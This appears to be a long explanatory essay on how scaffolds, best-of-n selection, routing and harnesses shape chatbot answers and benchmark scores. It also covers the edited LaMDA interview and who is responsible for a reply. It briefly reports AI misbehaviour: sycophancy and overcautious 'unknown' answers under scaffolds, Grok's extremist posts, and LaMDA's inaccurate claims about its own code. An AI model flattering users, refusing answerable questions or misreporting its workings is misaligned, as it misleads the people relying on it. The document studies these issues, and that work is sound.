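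*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested a remedy on tasks in which a simulated user revealed the details gradually. A second model inferred the task from the user's messages alone and checked the chatbot's replies against it. When it found a problem, the software discarded the replies and rebuilt the context. On coding tasks, success rose from 15.8% to 64.4%. The researchers picked hard cases and regenerated only the last reply, so ordinary users would probably see a smaller gain.

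The replies also had to be hidden from the second model. When it could read them while working out the task, accuracy on two of the three kinds of task fell below the level with no remedy, and telling it to ignore them did not close the gap.

But in a test where the chatbot had to use software tools, deleting all its replies reduced success to 0% for every model, because only those replies contained the results of its tool calls. The chatbot also needs its earlier draft when a user writes "sharpen the second sentence".

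In best-of-n sampling, a selector's mistake can affect later replies too. Suppose the selector chooses a polished reply based on a misinterpretation of the request over a clumsy but correct one. The misinterpretation then stays in the context for the rest of the conversation, while the correct reply is discarded.

### Choosing the best reply at every turn

A selector that scores single replies accurately can still choose one that makes the conversation as a whole less likely to succeed. Suppose a request is ambiguous, and a full answer based on a guess scores 0.8 while a clarifying question scores 0.5. A selector that picks the higher score will always choose the guess. If the guess is right 40% of the time and the user manages to correct 30% of the wrong ones, the task succeeds in 58% of conversations. With the clarifying question, it would succeed in 90%.

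*From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) studies the same difficulty in routing, where software picks one of several models to answer each message. The paper calls it myopic to pick the model with the best immediate score, because the reply influences what the user asks next. Choosing turn by turn is safe only if the user's later messages don't depend on the earlier conversation, which is rarely true in a chat. The proposed router therefore learns from a score for the whole dialogue.

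*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) found such a conflict in simulated five-turn chats. One language model played users such as a child or an expert and rated each reply, and another judged whether the whole conversation had satisfied that user. Optimising only the single replies could make the conversation worse, because some harmful replies looked acceptable individually. Software that learned how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness for each kind of user got the best results. Because the experiment used simulated users and trained the models' behaviour instead of using best-of-n, it is better evidence for the general point than for the size of the effect in a product.

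### What the user sees

Selection can make a chatbot's tone steadier than the model's. Suppose 30% of a model's replies are curt, and these are spread evenly over the lower-scoring half of its replies. If the software draws one reply per turn, only 3% of ten-reply chats will have no curt replies, compared with 68% if it draws four and shows the one with the highest score. A user could easily take this steadiness for a stable character. These figures ignore the influence of earlier replies, which would tend to make the tone even steadier.

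Filters can break that impression suddenly, as when DeepSeek's app erased an answer or ChatGPT stopped at the name "David Mayer". What happens next depends on what the software leaves in the context. If it keeps a stock refusal, the model continues from that refusal and may refuse again. If it keeps the erased answer, the model may refer to text the user can no longer see. If it removes the whole exchange, the chatbot will seem to have forgotten the question. When Anthropic introduced its "refusal" code for developers in 2025, it told them to remove or change the refused turn before continuing, because otherwise the refusals would continue.

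Software can also change the model in the middle of a chat. In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a router that switched models for individual messages on sensitive and emotional topics. Anthropic's handovers from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 are another example.

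The replacement model receives the previous model's replies, normally labelled as the chatbot's own. It may therefore keep their tone and repeat their mistakes, which can hide the switch. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, the four models similarly continued from replies already in the public chats. A sudden change in style or ability may indicate a switch, but sampling can also cause such a change.

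### What a model can report about its software

Users who suspect a filter or a switch often ask the chatbot, but its answer is weak evidence. The network can draw only on its context and what it learned in training, which normally don't include the number of candidates for the current reply, their scores or the filter's thresholds. Selection also happens after the network has written the candidates, so if they give different accounts of how the system works, the user gets the one with the highest score.

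In 2022, Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, asked LaMDA how he could tell that it really had feelings. LaMDA replied that its code contained variables for keeping track of emotions. Lemoine objects in *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, which contains the exchange, that checking is "not quite that easy", because the code is largely a neural network with billions of weights and nobody knows how to find feelings in it. LaMDA's answer fits a conventional program in which a programmer had named a variable "sadness", rather than LaMDA itself.

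A language model can correctly identify its own output without examining itself. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Janus' GPT Wrangling* that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase and then wrote that the text was an example of a language model's output. Its training data included discussions of the previous model, GPT-2, getting stuck in the same way, so the sentence was a likely continuation of repetitive text.

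A chatbot is better able to report what is in its context, such as the note in Opus 5's system prompt about redirected requests. Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, which it can do reliably if the software supplies the name. But models also make mistakes about text they can read. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* describes models that misstate an earlier turn, after which the conversation continues as if the wrong version were the original.

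### People as selectors

Many chat apps have a button that generates another reply. A user who presses it until a reply is satisfactory acts as a filter that redraws rejected replies, and the accepted reply becomes part of the context. Suppose the user accepts one reply in four at each of ten turns. The chance that the first reply is acceptable at all ten turns is 1 in 4^10, or about one in a million. Someone who later reads the finished chat does not see the thirty or so rejected replies.

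Other interfaces are built for this kind of selection. According to *preface to simulacra and simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus first encountered GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, and later built a tool called Loom. Loom displays a text as a branching tree, and at any point the user can generate several continuations, follow one, and return later to try another. If there are four continuations at each of ten points, a published story is one of over a million possible paths.

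Janus counted the "bits of selection" that had gone into some texts. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one of four paragraphs counts as 2 bits. Choosing one of n candidates adds at most log2 n bits, which is 4 bits for n = 16. Twenty choices among 16 candidates therefore add at most 80 bits.

One choice among 16 candidates can make a given continuation at most 16 times as likely, so twenty choices can make a given text at most 16^20 times as likely. That is 2^80, or about 10^24, which corresponds to 80 bits. The user needs only 320 candidates, sixteen at each step. To get the same maximum by choosing among complete texts, the user would have to generate about 10^24 of them. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter. By that estimate, 80 bits is about what a person would contribute by typing 80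 letters, so a user can change a story's direction considerably without writing any of it.

Selection usually adds less than the maximum. Picking at random adds nothing, and picking among nearly identical candidates adds very little. Alexander reports that when he asked for a random number, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback almost always answered 63, whereas an older version gave varied answers. Even with varied candidates and a consistent ranking, only the very best continuations become 16 times as likely. The average shift, measured by KL divergence, is at most 2.6 bits per choice, or 53 bits over twenty choices.

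A count of the bits of selection can also be too low if it covers only the path that survived. Suppose someone reaches a good passage by choosing twice from four options, which is 4 bits. They then explore 200 alternatives, find nothing better and publish the original passage. The path through the tree still counts as 4 bits, but choosing that passage over the alternatives could have added over 7 bits.

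Alexander gives an example with several layers of selection. He quotes a GPT-3 story in the style of a Harry Potter fan novel, in which the characters seem close to discovering that a language model is writing them. He then calls it a "rigged demo", because Janus had picked among branches for a long time and chosen a favourite from the results, and Alexander had quoted the best parts of that. The excerpt is good evidence that GPT-3 could produce such passages with help, but little evidence of how often it did so without help.

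In the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an early user argued that a collection of highlights biases even readers who know it is one, because their emotional impression doesn't adjust. The user suggested that interfaces should save the replies that the person or the software's "best-of" ranking rejected, and let people share their settings, so that readers could judge how good the generator was by itself.

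### How Lemoine assembled the LaMDA interview

The best-known curated transcript is the interview in which LaMDA claims to be a person. Lemoine and a colleague prepared it for other Google employees, and Lemoine published it in June 2022.

The "Interview Methodology" section of the internal document explains how Lemoine and his colleague made the interview. It combines four conversations that Lemoine had with LaMDA on 28 March 2022 and five that his colleague had on 30 March. They cut the material mainly to make it short enough to read in one sitting. They sometimes changed the order of the exchanges because the original conversations digressed, and they rewrote some of their own questions, usually where they joined text from different conversations. The transcript marks eighteen questions as edited.

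Lemoine writes that LaMDA's responses are complete and verbatim. But when he or his colleague had typed "continue" or "go on", they sometimes joined the resulting replies into one long answer to the first question. The note at the head of the public version, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), mentions the merged sessions and edited questions but not the reordering or the joined replies. Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* used documents that the Washington Post had obtained to draw attention to the editing.

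The editors worked openly, and the internal document linked to the full transcripts so that colleagues could check the changes. But the editing greatly limits what the interview can show. LaMDA wrote each reply in a particular context, and the edited version often places a different context before it. Even a verbatim reply can look more perceptive, or more consistent with an earlier remark, if the question before it has changed. When LaMDA seems to return to a theme, the reader cannot tell whether it was following its own earlier words or the editors had joined two conversations.

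Merging the conversations makes it especially hard to judge the claim that LaMDA had a lasting personality. Lemoine writes that LaMDA generates "personas", whose properties can vary from one conversation to another, and he calls this potentially one of the most important things he and his colleague learned. The interview presents nine conversations as if they had one continuous speaker, so readers can't see how much that speaker varied between them.

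It is also unclear which network produced the replies. The two engineers used a demonstration page with a persona labelled "OG LaMDA", and Lemoine notes that the page hid which models were connected to it. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, the published LaMDA system returned its "highest-rated response". If the demonstration did the same, the software had selected each reply before Lemoine and his colleague chose which replies to print.

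The interview is still evidence that LaMDA could write fluent, emotional replies about itself, since the editors did not write those replies. In an early question, marked as edited, Lemoine assumed that LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. Finding out how often LaMDA wrote fluent, emotional replies about itself, and under what conditions, would require asking the same questions many times in fresh conversations, with some versions worded as if LaMDA were a person and others as if it were not.

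In a single contrasting trial, Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It said no and called itself an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine told her that LaMDA thought she wanted a robot because she had never treated it like a person. If he was right, his own questions would have affected the answers he received in the same way.

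## Measuring how much of a result is due to the scaffold

When Tiku and Lemoine got different answers from LaMDA, their questions, the earlier conversation and the random draws all differed, so nobody can tell which of these caused the difference. Researchers can separate such causes with a crossed experiment, in which they run every model with every scaffold on the same test items.

### Why a gain may have no unique split

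Suppose a company replaces both its model and its scaffold, and its benchmark score rises from 40 to 90. An engineer then tests the old model with the new scaffold and the new model with the old scaffold.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 60 |
| New model | 50 | 90 |

If the company had changed the model first, the model would have added 10 points and the scaffold 40. If it had changed the scaffold first, the scaffold would have added 20 and the model 30. Both orders give the same total gain of 50, and the data give no reason to prefer either. Averaging them gives 20 points to the model and 30 to the scaffold. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide joint earnings among partners.

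The two orders give different results because the model and the scaffold interact, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The interaction is 90 − 60 − 50 + 40 = 20 points. The new model alone adds 10 points and the new scaffold alone adds 20, so the remaining 20 appear only when the company makes both changes. That could happen if the new scaffold returned error messages from failed programs and only the new model could use them. The average gives half of those 20 points to each change, which is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't identify a cause. For most decisions the four scores are more useful than the split. For example, a customer keeping the old model should expect the new scaffold to add 20 points, not the average of 30.

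The size of an interaction between model and scaffold also depends on the scale used to measure it. If a scaffold halves the errors of two models, it might take one from 60% to 80% correct and the other from 80% to 90%. The weaker model gains twice as many percentage points, although the scaffold removes the same proportion of errors from both.

Measuring an interaction takes a lot of data because the errors in all four scores add up. If each score in the example came from a separate set of 100 tasks, the interaction would have a standard error of about 9 points, and its true size could plausibly be from 2 to 38 points. Using the same tasks for all four scores usually reduces the error, since an unusually hard set lowers them all together.

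### Six models, three scaffolds and 60,112 answers

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used a crossed design to find out whether safety scores measured on a bare model still hold once the model has a scaffold. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2, in the versions available in February 2026. Each answered the same questions in a direct call and through three scaffolds:

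- In ReAct, the model could reason, call a tool and read the result, for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the question itself.
- In the critic scaffold, a second instance of the same model reviewed the draft for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first could then revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each in a separate call, and combined the results in a final call.

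The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses unsafe requests without also refusing harmless ones. The fourth benchmark, on sycophancy, asks for an opinion after the user has made their views clear. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data, and set a margin of 2 percentage points within which a scaffold would count as equivalent to a direct call.

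Overall, 75.9% of answers from direct calls counted as safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 points, well within the margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

The ReAct result is less reassuring than it looks because most of the comparison was between two single calls with different prompts. In about three quarters of the ReAct answers, the model never called a tool and the scaffold called the model only once.

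The critic's average effect was small because larger effects in opposite directions cancelled out. It raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA by 4.1 points, but cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on the BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer. Map-reduce also had mixed effects, lowering the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points and raising the score on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4.

### The same scaffold with opposite effects

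Model and scaffold interact most strongly on the sycophancy questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that did not side with the user.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |
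| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 |

Map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus's score by 16.8 and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Opus scores 38 points higher than Llama 4 at resisting the user's opinion in a direct call, but only 2.4 points higher under map-reduce. A developer who chose between the two models based on their direct-call scores would get almost none of the expected benefit with map-reduce.

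Llama's gain doesn't necessarily mean it reasoned better, because a scaffold that garbled the question and made models choose partly at random would also pull high and low scores towards each other.

Gringras looked for another explanation in the sub-questions the models wrote. When these mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions, the final answers resisted the user 25.4% of the time, compared with 39.7% when they didn't. Opus mentioned them on half of the questions and Llama on a quarter, which fits the direction of both changes. But Gringras did this analysis after the results were in, and the questions on which a model mentions politics may be the ones on which it would have agreed with the user anyway.

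Gringras calculated that the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The scaffold figure is small because effects in opposite directions cancel out and two of the three scaffolds barely changed the average. A study of the same models with more scaffolds like map-reduce would have found that scaffolds explained a larger share of the variation.

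### Lost answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but map-reduce often left the options out of the worker calls. Each worker received only its sub-question, while the final call received the original question with its options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found option labels in half of the inputs to the step that splits the question, but in at most 4% of the inputs to any worker. The workers therefore answered open-ended questions, and the final call had to match their answers to the options.

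To test how much this mattered, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to take them into account. Five models answered 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
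| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Across all five models, restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss. It recovered 91% for Opus and none for Llama. The note also changed the workers' instructions, so the recovery may not be due entirely to the options. The test did not include the sycophancy questions, and missing options may have little to do with the swings in those results.

Much of the 7.3-point drop thus reflects a mismatch between the scaffold and the test. Real users seldom attach a list of options to their questions, so this particular loss might not occur in a product. But other information in a request could go missing in the same way, such as a warning that the user is allergic to penicillin.

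Whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended affects the results even when no scaffold splits the question up. Gringras gave five models matched questions in both forms, and they resisted the user's opinion 33.7% of the time with answer options and 53.3% without. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the models scored 85.4% with options but 76.2% without. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps reflect differences in both behaviour and scoring.

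### Instructions and scoring inside the experiment

A scaffold consists of a structure and the prompts inside it, and the main experiment could not separate their effects. In a second experiment, the wording of the prompts affected accuracy much more than the number of calls did. This experiment kept the structure fixed at four calls and varied only how forceful the instructions to check for bias were. With minimal instructions, accuracy on BBQ stayed within 4 points of a direct call for every model. With the most forceful instructions, accuracy fell by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, mainly because models began to answer "unknown" when the passage did contain the answer.

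The software that scores the answers can distort the comparison too. An earlier version of the paper used keywords to detect refusals. When Gringras replaced them with a language model as judge, four of five exploratory findings changed, and one apparent shift in DeepSeek's behaviour went from a fall of 14.2 points to a rise of 3.6.

Estimates of a scaffold's effect can also disagree because they treat unreadable answers differently. Under map-reduce, the software could not extract an option from 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers. Counting these as unsafe makes the scaffold's effect on Opus −14.7 points, while leaving them out makes it −10.7. The first figure is a better guide to how the whole system performs, and the second to how the model answers when its answer is readable.

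Gringras states several limits. The scaffolds are plain default versions without web search, memory or the tuning that companies do before release. The sycophancy questions came from an earlier Claude model, which might help or hurt Opus 4.6. Opus also built most of the test software, but the loss under map-reduce is still 5.6 points when Opus is left out of the analysis. The benchmarks measure bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, so the results may not apply to dangerous capabilities or deception.

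None of the four set-ups used best-of-n sampling, which draws several candidate answers and picks the one with the highest score, so the study doesn't estimate how that method affects safety. A crossed experiment to measure this would need to add the number of candidates and the selector as factors. Testing only two options each for the model, prompt, selector, filter and number of candidates would require 32 combinations.

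### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

A scaffold's effect on measured ability can be far larger than these safety differences. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

After GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI examined the harness, the software that ran the test. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the software summarise long histories instead of cutting them.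 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested the newer GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings of how much the model reasons:

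| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The usual headline comparison, 62.7% with the standard harness against 99.9% with the adapter, uses the best reasoning setting for each. When both use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 80 at "low". Changing the setting moves the score by 45 points with the standard harness and by 3 with the adapter, so someone who had used only the adapter would conclude that the setting hardly matters for these games. The 99.9% result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

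GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and scored 100%, again with a provider adapter, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to the ARC Prize post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Together with the best September scores, this makes another two-by-two table:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
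|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The new model adds 7.6 points with the standard harness and 0.1 with the adapter. Averaging over the two orders attributes about 4 points to the model and 33 to the adapter. But the adapter scores had no room left to rise, so this split is a poor measure of how much the model improved. The standard harness can still show a difference between the two models.

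Astra's score of 99.9% depended on both the model and the harness. Much the same two harness features raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, and that was on a public set of games where Sol scored above its official result even without them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore goes too far in crediting the harness alone. It would be equally wrong to attribute the whole difference between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's official 7.8% to progress in the model, because the harness changed as well.

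OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its products, since those best match what customers get. ARC Prize still sees a use for the standard harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison across companies, and because ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now reports both scores with labels, which seems right because a buyer and a researcher comparing models want to know different things.

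Large gaps also occur with models from companies other than OpenAI. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with that harness, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. Strands Agents was testing its own product, and the two scores are comparable only if they come from the same games.

### Leaderboards that list the model and the scaffold

Most leaderboards for agents rank finished systems. Each entry on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard names both an agent and a model, but the teams that submit results choose the pairs, so many combinations are missing. If the best model appears only with the best scaffold, readers cannot tell how much each contributed to the score.

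The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere described in October 2025, set out to compare models, scaffolds and benchmarks together. It began with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. One of the benchmarks, CORE-Bench, asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. By December 2025 the leaderboard had results for two Claude models with both CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for that benchmark, and Anthropic's Claude Code:

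| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The newer model scores 9 points lower than the older one with CORE-Agent, but 36 points higher with Claude Code. Anyone who had seen only the CORE-Agent results would have badly misjudged the newer model. The test has only 45 tasks, so the 9-point drop could be chance, but the 45-point change in the gap between the models is about three times its standard error. The team then checked the grading by hand, found that it had rejected correct work, and raised the score of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code to 95%.

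### What a benchmark report has to disclose

Readers need a description of the software that produced a score to interpret it. The description should include how many answers the software drew for each question, and whether the score is an average over those answers or measures coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer. If a selector chose among the answers, the description should also include what the selector was and what information it had access to. If it had access to the benchmark's own tests, the score is a measure of coverage.

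The report should include all prompts in full, even those the scaffold sends between its own calls, because forceful wording alone lowered Mistral's score by 22 points. Output filters also affect the score, which depends on whether a blocked answer is counted as a failure, left out of the total or sent to a weaker model.

Discarded attempts are the easiest thing to leave out of a report. If a system solves half of all tasks on average, and its developers run a 100-task benchmark ten times and publish only the best run, they can expect to report about 58% without having improved the system. Dropping failed tasks has a similar effect. If the system fails 50 of the 100 tasks and the developers exclude 10 of those failures because they were crashes, the score rises from 50% to 56%.

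Gringras gives an example of proper disclosure by explaining why the analysis excluded 2,696 of 62,808 records. Of these, 625 were empty answers, most of which had hit the limit on output length, and 5 were answers the judge could not score. Another 66 were stored with the prompt for a different question. The remaining 2,000 were sycophancy answers that should have come from Gemini 3 Pro but came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a record of which model had served each request, the study would have attributed Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to Gemini 3 Pro.

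Gringras also recommends reporting a direct-call baseline and results with and without answer options, and checking which instructions reach each call inside the scaffold. Evaluation dates are important because commercial services change, but an audit that Gringras cites found that only 18.4% of 4,766 academic papers explicitly stated one. Publishing the result for each question would let others make paired comparisons and recalculate totals under different rules.

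Outside testers can disclose only the software they control. A "direct call" to a commercial service may still pass through the provider's own filters and routing. If the provider selects from several candidate answers without disclosing this, testers will attribute the effect to the model.

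## Who or what is responsible for an answer

When a chatbot gives a customer wrong advice, people who ask who is responsible can mean different things. An engineer may want to know which component led to the wrong advice. A reader may want to know whose statement it was, and a customer who lost money wants to know who has to pay. These questions can have different answers for the same reply. A reward model may have selected it from sixteen candidates, the reader may take it for the opinion of a named character, and the company that runs the website may owe the refund.

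### Swap tests on a single answer

To find out which component made the difference, a tester can change one and keep the rest. The tester puts the question to the same model with a different scaffold, then to a different model with the original scaffold. As with ablations of a prompt, the tester compares rates over many samples. The rates below, for a dangerous piece of medical advice, are invented.

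| | Scaffold in use | Other scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model in use | 10% | 1% |
| Other model | 0.5% | 0.1% |

If P is the rate in the product and P′ the rate after a swap, the share of dangerous answers that would not have appeared without the swapped component is at least

(P − P′) / P

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many lung cancers among smokers are due to smoking. It gives a minimum because the swapped set-up may give some of its dangerous answers in cases where the original would have answered safely. Here the scaffold accounts for at least 90% of the dangerous answers and the model for at least 95%. The shares add up to more than 100% because at least 85% of the answers needed both, and neither can be singled out as the cause of those answers.

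The formula can also give both the model and the scaffold a zero share of responsibility. This happens when the model in use and the scaffold in use can each produce the advice without the other. Likewise, removing prompt lines one at a time can miss two lines that are each enough to cause a problem. Courts face the same difficulty with the "but for" test, under which an act counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. When two people each start a fire and either fire alone would have burnt down the house, many American courts drop the test and hold both liable.

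The result also depends on what the tester swaps in. A filter that misses 30% of dangerous answers looks like a cause of harm compared with one that misses 5%, but like a safeguard compared with no filter. Experiments can't determine what the product should have contained, so people have to agree on that before they can call the filter the cause.

### Whether the model is always the source

One argument holds that the model is the source of every answer, because a selector can only return answers sampled from it. Best-of-n makes an answer at most n times as likely, and it cannot produce a trait the model never shows, as Shapira and colleagues proved. The model also narrows down the possible texts far more than the selector does. Specifying one 50-token text from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes about 780 bits. If the model gives each token of a reply a probability of one in four, its probabilities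 account for about 680 of those bits. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates accounts for at most 10 more.

Choosing from many candidates can make a rare answer typical. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears at least once in 1,000 draws with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A selector that picks this answer whenever it appears will therefore return it in about 63% of replies. Users of the product would consider the behaviour normal, but someone who queried the model directly would rarely see it. Picking a candidate at random would return the answer in only 0.1% of replies, so the selector accounts for at least 99.8% of these answers.

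The same calculation applies to the model, though. With a model that gives the answer once in a million draws, the product would return it in only 0.1% of replies, so the original model also accounts for at least 99.8%. The model determines which answers are available and how rare they are, and the selector determines which of them users see. A selector contributes only 10 bits, but even one bit can decide whether a reply tells a patient to take two medicines together or never to combine them.

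Few chat products are likely to generate 1,000 candidates for each reply. With sixteen candidates, selection could make an answer that the model gives about once in 1,000 tries appear in at most 1.6% of replies, so the model is still the better place to look for the cause of very rare behaviour in ordinary chat. But sixteen candidates are enough for selection to make a trait common if it already appears in a tenth of the model's answers.

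People can also select answers after the software has finished. If a chatbot sends a million replies a day, a one-in-1,000 answer appears about a thousand times a day even if no software selects for it, and users post these rare answers as screenshots.

The argument that the model is the source of an answer is weaker when the other possible source is a prompt. If an operator puts a sentence in the system prompt and tells the model to repeat it, the operator wrote the sentence. Most prompts determine only part of the answer, supplying a topic or an attitude and leaving the wording to the model.

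### xAI's explanation of July 2025

xAI blamed three lines in Grok's instructions, and not the underlying model, for the bot's extremist posts. Its ablations are only half of a swap test, because it reported no results for other models. As the medical example shows, both halves can give shares of 90% or more, so xAI may well be right that the lines made the difference and still be wrong to clear the model.

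Willison (2025) quotes the three lines in full, and none of them mentions Hitler, Jews or Nazism. They prescribe an attitude and tell Grok to match the tone of the thread. The last line also told Grok not to repeat information already in the post, so a reply to an extremist post had to match its tone and add something new. The extremist content must have come from the users' posts, other text in the context or the model's training. For replies to harmless posts, training is the most likely source.

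The Grok episode also fits the idea of a rare answer becoming typical, with a prompt in place of the selector. Grok had been replying to people on X for months without calling itself MechaHitler, then did so within a day of the update. xAI reported that three sentences about tone had overridden the bot's core values. If that is right, the result depended partly on the network, because some models keep to their safety training under a bad prompt better than others. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, the choice of model affected refusals far more than the prompt did.

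### Selection that has become part of the model

Swap tests on a finished product do not detect selection that took place during training. Google retrained LaMDA's generator on 800,000 turns of dialogue that LaMDA's classifiers had kept, so the generator would still lean towards the kind of reply the classifiers favoured even with the filter and ranking removed.

Meta trained Llama 2 directly on answers that a reward model had picked by best-of-n selection. According to Meta's 2023 paper, only the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, produced these answers. Meta also trained the smaller chat versions on them, so some of the smaller models' habits come from a different model's answers and the reward model's selections.

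Best-of-n distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate its own best-of-n output, can run in repeated rounds. If every round imitates best-of-4 perfectly, k rounds have the same effect as selecting from 4^k candidates. This is what happens to a one-in-1,000 answer that the selector always ranks first:

| Rounds of training | Equivalent number of candidates | Chance in a single draw |
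|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 64 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 256 | 22.6% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 64.1% |

After five rounds, a direct call returns the answer 64% of the time without a selector. A tester running a swap test would attribute this entirely to the model, since replacing the scaffold changes nothing. Real imitation is imperfect, and training might lose the rare answer or spread it to other prompts. But the table shows why the model and the selector can both be responsible for one answer. To measure the selector's contribution, a tester needs the model from before the training, or a copy of that earlier model trained with a different selector. Outsiders can sometimes get the earlier version of an open-weight model, but usually only the developer has the earlier version of a closed one.

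A swap test can therefore identify what caused an answer when the software produced it, but not who introduced that cause. Knowing who did matters a great deal when one company trains the model and another builds the product, but hardly matters with LaMDA, because Google made the generator, the classifiers and the filter.

### Whose statement it is

Someone could know the full causal history of a reply and still not know who said it. Loi (2026) argues in *This Is So Claude!* that finding out which technical processes produced a reply doesn't establish what AI entities were involved, or how many. Loi adds that recognising a style doesn't identify the speaker either, since a human parody or another company's model can sound just like Claude.

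The philosopher David Chalmers gives the most detailed list of candidates. His talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues that users talk to virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation. He credits these entities only with "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as though it believed something. He admits that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some by that standard, in a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* by the blogger Congdon (2025).

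*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out why Chalmers settles on what he calls a thread, a series of running instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. He rejects the model itself because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently across contexts to have one set of beliefs. He also rejects a particular machine, since a conversation can move between data centres and each chip serves many users at once.

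On this view, the user still has the same interlocutor after the software switches models in the middle of a chat. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because a network stores internal results for each token it reads or writes, and a different network can't use them and has to process the transcript afresh. In their example, Claude was asked to write a rhyming line after one ending in "grab it", and had a representation of the word "rabbit" active before it began. A second model that took over halfway through the line would receive the words written so far but not the plan, and might well end the line differently. They conclude that a conversation that switches models contains successive minds, though they grant that brain surgery might conceivably do something similar to one person.

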